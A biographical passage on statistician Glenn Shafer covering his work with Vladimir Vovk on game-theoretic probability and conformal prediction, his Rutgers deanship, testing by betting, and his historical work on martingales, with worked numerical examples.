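Vovk wrote to Shafer from Moscow in January 1992, enclosing one of his papers. He had read *The Unity and Diversity of Probability* and found in it the ideas that had been guiding his own research. Shafer thought the paper obviously brilliant and totally mystifying. Vovk (2025) recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* that he became Kolmogorov's student in 1980, after attending a talk for undergraduates. Kolmogorov was then trying to say what it means for a particular finite sequence of data to be random.

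Within a couple of months Shafer and Vovk were discussing a collaboration. Philip Dawid, a statistician in London, influenced them both. He held that we should judge a forecaster only by comparing the forecasts with what happened, and ignore what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. Shafer visited Vovk in Moscow for a week in May 1994, and they met again in June 1995 at a seminar in Aalborg, Denmark, hosted by the statistician Steffen Lauritzen.

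By then Vovk had replaced trees with games. In a game, a player can announce each probability as play proceeds, whereas a tree needs a probability in advance for every branch, including those never taken. When the group talked about how hard it was to publish new ideas in journals, Lauritzen suggested writing a book. Shafer hesitated because he still hoped to finish his own great book on probability, but Vovk insisted, and Shafer agreed in the summer of 1996.

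### Probability as a betting game

The result was *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001). In the simplest version of its game, each round has three moves:

1. Forecaster announces a probability *p* for some event, such as rain tomorrow.
2. Skeptic chooses a stake *M*, which may be positive or negative.
3. Reality announces *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Skeptic's capital then changes by *M*(*y* − *p*). In effect, he buys *M* tickets at price *p*, each of which pays $1 if it rains. If *p* is 0.7 and Skeptic thinks rain is less likely than that, he can sell ten tickets by choosing *M* = −10. He gains $7 if the day is dry and loses $3 if it rains. He must bet so that his capital can never fall below zero.

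The law of large numbers is the theorem that the frequency of an event approaches its probability in the long run. In the game, it becomes a theorem about what Skeptic can do. Suppose Forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, but it rains on 60 percent of days. Skeptic starts with $1 and always sets *M* to a fifth of his current capital. His capital grows by 10 percent on each rainy day and shrinks by 10 percent on each dry one. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, he has $4.50. After 1,000 days at the same rate, he has more than $3 million, and he has never risked more than his first dollar.

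In general, if Skeptic always sets *M* to a fraction *ε* of his capital, where *ε* is at most 1/2, then after *n* rounds

log(capital) ≥ *ε* × (sum of *y* − *p*) − *ε*²*n*.

If the average of *y* − *p* is at least 2*ε*, the right-hand side is at least *ε*²*n*, so the capital grows exponentially. Skeptic doesn't know the size or direction of Forecaster's error in advance, so he divides his dollar among accounts that use *ε* = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with a matching set that bets in the other direction. Unless the average of *y* − *p* tends to zero, at least one account grows without limit.

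By this theorem, either the forecasts are right on average or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich. This holds however Reality behaves, even if Reality follows no probabilities or tries to make Skeptic lose.

The French mathematician Jean Ville had the central idea in the 1930s. Richard von Mises had defined randomness by the failure of gambling systems, and Ville showed that von Mises's notion of a gambling system was too narrow. He allowed more general strategies and studied the gambler's running capital, which he called a martingale. He proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some strategy, starting from a finite sum, makes the gambler infinitely rich if the event happens. Ville fixed all the probabilities in advance, whereas Shafer and Vovk let a player called Forecaster choose them as the game goes along.

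### Kolmogorov and Cournot

In Kolmogorov's theory, probability is a measure, like length or area, on a set of possible outcomes. By the law of large numbers, the outcomes in which the frequency does not converge to the probability together have measure zero. Applying the theorem still requires explaining what measure zero has to do with the world. In *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Shafer and Vovk (2003) traced Kolmogorov's answer to Cournot's principle, named after Augustin Cournot, a writer Shafer had admired as a student. According to this principle, an event of very small probability that is singled out in advance will not happen. Kolmogorov gave only two pages of his book to such questions, and later mathematicians adopted his axioms but largely ignored his philosophy.

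The game has its own version of Cournot's principle: Skeptic will not multiply the capital he risks by a large factor. Shafer had been arguing for something like it since the 1980s, before he knew Vovk. The two versions are closely related, because the game also yields probabilities. The upper probability of an event is the smallest sum Skeptic can start with and be sure of having at least $1 if the event happens, without ever going into debt. When this sum is one cent, Skeptic can multiply his money by 100 if the event happens.

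In *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, Frongillo (2025) finds both approaches in the 1654 letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat. Suppose two equally good players are competing for $100 in a best-of-three contest, and one has lost the first match. Fermat would count the ways the last two matches could go. She wins the prize in one of four, so her position is worth $25. Pascal would work backwards. If she wins the next match, the players are level and her share is $50. If she loses, she gets nothing, so her share now is $25. Pascal's method also gives a betting strategy. Someone with $25 can bet it all on her in the next match and, if she wins, bet the resulting $50 on her in the last one. He ends up with $100 exactly when she wins the prize.

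In *Prequential probability*, Vovk (2009) proved that, for yes-or-no events, an event's upper probability in the game equals the highest probability that any complete forecasting strategy would give it. The proof covers every event that matters in practice. So in this setting, a statistician who rejects forecasts because an improbable event happened can justify doing so with either theory. The game requires less, because a weather forecaster can play it using satellite pictures and experience, without a probability for every possible sequence of days. The general relation between the two theories is less clear, and Frongillo lists several fundamental questions as open.

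Shafer and Vovk also applied the game to different settings by changing who or what plays each role. In finance, the day's opening prices can be Forecaster's move and the closing prices Reality's. A testable version of the efficient-market hypothesis is then that an investor playing Skeptic won't multiply his capital by a large factor. Shafer also used the game to revise de Finetti's account of subjective probability. De Finetti had people offer bets at their own odds to anyone who wanted them, which is dangerous if others know more. Shafer thought it was enough for someone to believe that she could not beat her own odds.

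The role of Forecaster led to a method called defensive forecasting, which Shafer, Vovk and the Japanese statistician Akimichi Takemura published in 2005. Suppose Forecaster knows Skeptic's strategy for the next round, and the stake *M* varies continuously with the forecast *p*. If some value of *p* makes *M* zero, Forecaster announces that value. Otherwise, Forecaster announces 1 if *M* is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. Skeptic can't gain in any of these cases. A forecaster can therefore pass a chosen statistical test without knowing how Reality works, though how informative the forecasts are depends on how demanding the test is.

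Shafer and Vovk began *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019) as a second edition of the 2001 book, but according to Aldrich and colleagues it soon became very different. It includes work by Takemura, Kei Takeuchi and others in Tokyo who had developed the theory in the meantime.

### Conformal prediction

Shafer's other book with Vovk came out of a project that had started without him. Alex Gammerman became head of computer science at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 1995. He wanted to create a center for machine learning there and recruited Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, a co-founder of statistical learning theory. In the summer of 1996 the three discussed Vapnik's support vector machines, a method of classifying data, and realized that the method could also indicate how reliable its predictions were. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits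 the earliest papers to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998 and to Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders in 1999.

Shafer co-authored the first book on conformal prediction, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005), but he was not one of the method's inventors. In the preface, signed in July 2004, the three explain that he joined only in the autumn of 2003, though he had earlier helped to develop some of the key ideas through his work with Vovk on game-theoretic probability. Shafer has been a visiting professor at Royal Holloway since 1996, but his c.v. lists no article written with Gammerman. The closest is a 1999 chapter on causality in a volume that Gammerman edited.

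Learning programs often predicted well but gave no useful estimate of how often they would be wrong. Theorists could prove upper limits on the probability of error, but for a standard set of handwritten digits these limits were typically greater than 1, and therefore uninformative.

Conformal prediction replaces a single guess with a set of answers. Suppose we have measured the petals of 19 irises of known species, and we want to identify a 20th flower from its petal length. We try each species in turn. First we pretend that the new flower is a setosa and give all 20 flowers a score for strangeness, such as the distance between a flower's petal length and the average for its species. We then count the flowers that are at least as strange as the new one, including the new one itself, and divide by 20. The result is called a p-value. The figures might look like this:

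| Species we try | Flowers at least as strange as the new one | p-value | Keep at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | No |
| Versicolor | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Virginica | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | Yes |

If the new flower were a setosa, it would be the strangest of the 20. This gives setosa a p-value of 1/20, so we exclude it and predict "versicolor or virginica". With fewer than 19 past examples, we could never exclude any species at the 5 percent level, because the smallest possible p-value would be more than 0.05.

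The probability that the set leaves out the true species is guaranteed to be at most 5 percent if the 20 flowers are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. When we try the true species, the new flower is no more likely than any of the others to be the strangest, so the chance that we wrongly exclude that species is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee holds for any scoring method that treats all 20 flowers alike, including one based on a neural network, but a poor method produces large sets that tell us little.

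The 5 percent error rate is also an average over all cases, so a program could be wrong about 1 percent of versicolors and 12 percent of virginicas and still meet it. Vovk and colleagues describe a variant that deals with this by comparing the new example only with past examples in the same category.

The more serious limitation is the assumption of exchangeability. It fails if we picked the first 19 irises in a wet valley and the 20th on a dry hillside, or if a hospital changes its scanner after training a diagnostic program. In a comment that Vovk quotes, Shafer wrote of the closely related assumption of independent, identically distributed data that "its inadequacy was always obvious", and that Leibniz had pointed out to Jacob Bernoulli that causes do not remain constant. Vovk says he is still uncertain whether the assumption is a good place to start. The 2005 book includes a test of exchangeability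 based on the betting game. A gambler bets against exchangeability as the data arrive, and a large gain is evidence that the assumption is wrong.

Assuming the data are independent and identically distributed is slightly stronger than assuming they are exchangeable, but it can't make the prediction sets much smaller. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman showed that any method with a valid guarantee under the stronger assumption can be turned into a conformal one without losing much precision.

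Shafer helped explain the method to a wider audience. *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, which he wrote with Vovk in 2007, grew out of a lecture he gave in San Diego that February. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2008. Interest grew slowly at first and then quickly. The publisher's description of the 2022 second edition of *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* mentions numerous applications in medicine and industry. By 2025 the field had its own annual symposium and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*.

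### Data without probability

Shafer has said more about the place of probability in machine learning than about machine learning in general. In May 2018 he gave an after-dinner talk to statisticians at the University of Michigan, published as *So much data. Who needs probability?* (2022). He told them that statisticians had been dealing with the paradoxes of ever more data since the French Revolution. The more data we have, he said, the more we know, and the more we think we know. He asked whether we still need probability to tell us what we don't know, and why anyone had thought that statistics needed it.

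Shafer's slides for his talk, *So much data… …who needs probability?* (Shafer, 2018), begin with dictionary definitions. A 1987 definition of statistics refers to "mathematical theories of probability", but the 2018 Wiktionary definitions of statistics and data science don't mention probability.

He was more critical of his own profession in *Comment* (Shafer, 2020), a short piece for *Statistical Science*. He compared mathematical statistics to the probability theory of Laplace's followers in the mid-nineteenth century, when people also made strong claims about how to use the theory. He wrote that analysts now widely misuse probability and increasingly do without it. He suggested that statisticians might need a philosophy of probability that makes "more modest and realistic claims".

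## Dean, return to statistics and retirement, 1997-2026

While writing his books with Vovk, Shafer also did a good deal of administrative work. In 1995-96 he organized the first major revision of the business school's MBA curriculum in over ten years. He directed its doctoral program from 1997 to 2000 and again from 2003 to 2010. According to Aldrich and colleagues, he agreed to direct it because he wanted to attract students who could work on the more mathematical side of causality and game-theoretic probability. Once in charge, he concentrated on helping the students already there.

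Many of those students had lingered for years, and they often left without a degree. Shafer reorganized the curriculum and the advising, admitted more minority students and directed funding to the students who most needed it. He let wealthier students pay their own way, which allowed the program to grow. Aldrich and colleagues report that a very large majority of students came to graduate within five years and find university positions. But they give no figures, and they are Shafer's friends and co-authors and drew on his recollections. They add that some colleagues thought he was better for the students than for the faculty.

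### The deanship

Shafer became interim dean in early 2011, when Michael Cooper left after three and a half years as dean. Aldrich and colleagues say that Cooper resigned suddenly and that Shafer took the job on an emergency basis. Rutgers University–Newark's *Glenn Shafer Appointed Interim Dean of Rutgers Business School* describes the change as "effective immediately" and gives no reason for Cooper's departure. Shafer dates his deanship from January, but Rutgers's president and its Newark chancellor, McCormick and Diner (2011), write in *Appointment of Dean, Rutgers Business School–Newark and New Brunswick* that the interim post began in February. On September 12 they named him dean through June 2014, and he stayed until the end of 2014.

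Before Shafer became dean, the university had committed the school to rapid growth. Until 2008, undergraduates on the New Brunswick campus could study business only in their last two years. When the school opened a four-year program there, it received more than 11,000 applications for fewer than 300 seats. According to Rutgers University's *Rutgers Continues Investment in the Future of the University*, the president expected the number of the school's undergraduates to rise from 1,900 to 3,200. The university also approved an $85 million building. An anonymous donor gave $10 million toward it, and the rest had to come from the revenue that the additional students would bring in.

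By the time Shafer and McCormick broke ground on the new building, applications for the fall of 2012 had risen more than 45 percent in a year, according to Rutgers University's *Facility is key element of plan to make Livingston Campus hub*. The building opened in September 2013, and the business school scheduled more than 230 classes there for the first semester (Rutgers Business School, 2013).

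Shafer's Rutgers faculty profile credits his deanship with new master's programs in marketing research, supply chain management, financial analysis and business analytics. The school also opened an office to help small businesses in Middlesex County and centers for entrepreneurship and real estate, and it raised money for new endowed professorships. Vikram Nanda became the first Albert R. Gamper Jr. Chair in Business in October 2013, and Shafer announced a chair in entrepreneurship named after George F. Farris. According to MetroMBA's *Rutgers Creates George F. Farris Chair in Entrepreneurship*, its holder would run a new research institute and start programs for students who wanted to found companies.

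Aldrich and colleagues say that Shafer and his team also made the student body more diverse and gave less privileged students more access. The faculty profile mentions stronger programs for women and under-represented minorities. TopMBA's *Rutgers Business School Appoints New Dean from Within*, a report on Shafer's successor, puts the share of women in the full-time MBA class of 2016 at 51 percent, which was very unusual for an American program. This figure from outside the school is consistent with the other two accounts, but a single class is weak evidence about four years of policy, and the figure doesn't cover students' incomes.

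Many professors had been pleased to have an accomplished scholar as dean instead of a professional administrator. According to Aldrich and colleagues, they were less happy when he made changes that the school's mission for its students required. This description favors Shafer, since it assumes the changes were necessary. TopMBA mentions that a student newspaper questioned in 2014 whether the faculty fully backed him. Neither account explains what the professors objected to.

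Lei Lei, the head of the supply chain management department, succeeded him on January 1, 2015. Shafer became a University Professor that year and taught in several departments.

### Testing by betting

Shafer had spent much of the previous two decades talking to people outside statistics. During a sabbatical in Paris in 1996-97, he gave 28 talks in Europe and Tunisia, only one of them in a statistics department. After his deanship he returned to the most familiar tool in statistics, the significance test. He had already written about testing with martingales in 2011, with Vovk, Alexander Shen and Nikolai Vereshchagin. In January 2018 he began giving a talk called "Hypothesis Testing as a Game", and by July 2019 he was using a blunter title, "Let's replace p-values with betting outcomes!"

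Shafer presented *Testing by betting* to the Royal Statistical Society on September 9, 2020. The society's journal published it in 2021 with a discussion and his response, 72 pages in all. He proposed that a scientist who tests a hypothesis should report the result of a bet against it. The method is a simple special case of the betting game in his books with Vovk.

Suppose we want to test whether a coin is fair. If it is, even odds are the right odds on every toss. A bettor who thinks that the chance of heads is really 0.7 can put 70 percent of her money on heads each time and 30 percent on tails. The winning side pays double, so a head multiplies her money by 1.4 and a tail multiplies it by 0.6. If she starts with $1 and ten tosses give eight heads, she finishes with

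1.4⁸ × 0.6² ≈ $5.31.

The factor of 5.3 is her evidence against the fair coin. The usual one-sided p-value, the probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, is 56/1,024, or about 0.055.

Her factor is also a likelihood ratio: the results are 5.3 times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.7 as they are if it is 0.5. Something similar is true of any fair bet. Let P(*y*) be the probability of the outcome *y* under the hypothesis, and let S(*y*) be the amount that a $1 bet then returns. The bet is fair if S has an average value of 1 under P. In that case the products S(*y*) × P(*y*) are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution Q, and

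S(*y*) = Q(*y*) / P(*y*).

Anyone who bets against a hypothesis is therefore backing a particular rival to it, whether or not she has thought of one.

### Stopping and continuing

A p-value depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. Suppose the tenth toss was a tail. If the plan was to toss the coin ten times, the p-value is 0.055. If the plan was to stop at the second tail, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin would take ten or more tosses to get there, which is 10/512, or about 0.02. The same ten tosses are therefore significant at the customary 5 percent level under the second plan but not the first, while the bettor has $5.31 under both.

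She can also look at her $5.31 and decide to continue. Seven heads in the next ten tosses would bring her to about $12.10, while five would leave her with $2.22. Another laboratory can take over the experiment and make its own bets, and the two factors multiply. With ordinary significance tests, deciding whether to continue after seeing the results produces false alarms. An experimenter who runs a standard 5 percent test on normally distributed data after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 percent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

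Betting avoids this because of a theorem proved by Jean Ville. If the coin is fair and the bettor never goes into debt, the probability that she will ever multiply her money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays and whatever rule she uses for stopping. She must decide each bet before the toss and count all the money she has risked. For example, someone who loses one dollar and then turns a second into $10 has multiplied his money by five.

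This protection makes the result weaker. Ville's theorem guarantees only that a fair coin would produce a factor of 5.3 or more with probability at most 1/5.3, or about 0.19, which is much less impressive than the p-value of 0.055. If an experimenter fixes the number of tosses in advance and sticks to it, the p-value gives the stronger result, and she doesn't need the freedom to add tosses that betting allows. Betting is more useful in fields where people routinely collect more data when a result looks promising.

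A defender of betting can also reply that p-values near 0.05 look like stronger evidence than they are. A bet that pays 1/√*p* − 1 dollars for each dollar staked is fair, because the payoff averages $1 when the hypothesis is true and *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This bet pays about $3.47 when *p* is 0.05, and only $9 even when *p* is 0.01.

The choice of bet is harder to defend, because bettors who see the same eight heads in ten tosses can report very different amounts:

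| Bettor's probability of heads | Value of $1 after eight heads and two tails |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | $0.03 |
| 0.55 | $1.74 |
| 0.7 | $5.31 |
| 0.8 | $6.87 |
| 0.9 | $4.41 |

Shafer's answer was to have the scientist report a betting target along with the outcome. The target is the amount the bettor can expect to reach, averaging on a logarithmic scale, if her view of the coin is correct. For the bettor who favors heads at 0.7, it is about $2.28 after ten tosses, so a reader can see that the experiment was too small to expect strong evidence from it. She would need 37 tosses to reach a target of $20. In a 2021 talk Shafer proposed that the target replace power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. The scientist still has to choose a bet, but the target makes it easier for others to judge whether the choice was sensible.

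By then other statisticians were working on similar methods, and the International Statistical Institute's world congress held a session on the subject in 2021. Shafer joined Aaditya Ramdas, Peter Grünwald and Vovk in writing a review of the field, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, which *Statistical Science* published in 2023. "Anytime-valid" means that the guarantees hold no matter when the researcher decides to stop collecting data. In a 2024 handbook chapter, Shafer presented the game as a way to resolve the dispute between Bayesians and frequentists, which had troubled him since Berkeley.

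### The history and the dangers of martingales

Shafer's interest in Ville was historical as well as mathematical. His host in Paris in 1996-97 was Jean-Yves Jaffray, Ville's former student and his successor at the University of Paris. Shafer also joined the Paris seminar on the history of probability, led by Marc Barbut. When the seminar launched an electronic journal in 2005, he joined its editorial board and translated many articles from French. With the journal's managing editor, Laurent Mazliak, he searched the archives to find out why the Germans had arrested the mathematician Émile Borel in 1941 and then released him.

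In 2009 the journal published a special issue on martingales. Shafer's longest contribution, *The education of Jean André Ville*, follows Ville's life and ideas up to his thesis defense in 1939. Shafer and Mazliak turned the issue into a book, *The Splendors and Miseries of Martingales* (2022). Shafer wrote chapters on martingales at the casino and on whether Ville invented them, and he co-wrote two on the study of randomness. He left out the long article on Ville because he planned to use it in a full biography.

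Gamblers were the first to use the word "martingale", for a system in which the player raises his bets after losing, most simply by doubling them. Suppose he has $63 and bets $1 at even odds, then $2, $4, $8, $16 and $32, stopping as soon as he wins. He finishes $1 ahead unless he loses six times in a row. At fair odds this happens on average once in 64 attempts, so he will usually go home a winner and may come to believe that he has a gift. But the one losing attempt costs him all $63, which cancels the $1 gains from the other 63.

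In 2025 Shafer and Valentin Dimitrov published *The martingale index*, which proposes a measure of self-deception in betting and finance. On his website Shafer describes imagined betting as fundamental to probability and its use in statistics. He also thinks his profession does too little to alert the public to the risks of betting real money, and he offers the article with Dimitrov as an example of how to do so. He wrote a two-page article, *On testing by imaginary betting*, for the July 2026 issue of *ERCIM News*, a European magazine on computing and mathematics.

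In July 2025 he was also completing a book, *An Introduction to Game-Theoretic Statistics*, which applies the betting game to statistical inference. We can draw conclusions from a forecaster's probabilities only if we trust the forecaster, who must earn that trust by surviving an opponent's bets. The book was not yet among the eight published books listed on Shafer's c.v. a year later.

### Honors and retirement

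Shafer's honors come from several fields, as his work does:

| Year | Honor | What it recognizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1983-84 | Guggenheim Fellowship | Achievement and promise in scholarship |
| 1990 | Fellow, Institute of Mathematical Statistics | Contributions to statistics and probability |
| 1992 | Fellow, American Association for Artificial Intelligence | Contributions to artificial intelligence |
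| 2001 | Fulbright Fellowship | Academic exchange, in his case a spring at the Free University of Berlin |
| 2004 | Gorenstein Award | Research and service at Rutgers; the university's most prestigious faculty award |
| 2009 | Honorary doctorate in economics, University of Economics, Prague | New approaches to using probability in finance, statistics and other fields |
| 2018 | Kampé de Fériet Award | Research on reasoning with uncertain information |
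| 2018 | Sarton Medal, University of Ghent | Work in the history of science |
| 2022 | Volume 141 of the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* | His work on the foundations and history of probability and statistics, for his 75th birthday |

Shafer's two awards in 2018 reflect different sides of his later work. He spoke about hypothesis testing as a game at the conference in Cádiz that gave him the first award. In Ghent, he lectured on how Blaise Pascal and Christiaan Huygens had based probability on games in the seventeenth century.

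Shafer retired from teaching in 2025, after about fifty years, and became University Professor Emeritus at Rutgers. That April he had returned to the business school at the University of Kansas, where he once held the Harper chair, to give a seminar on testing by betting.
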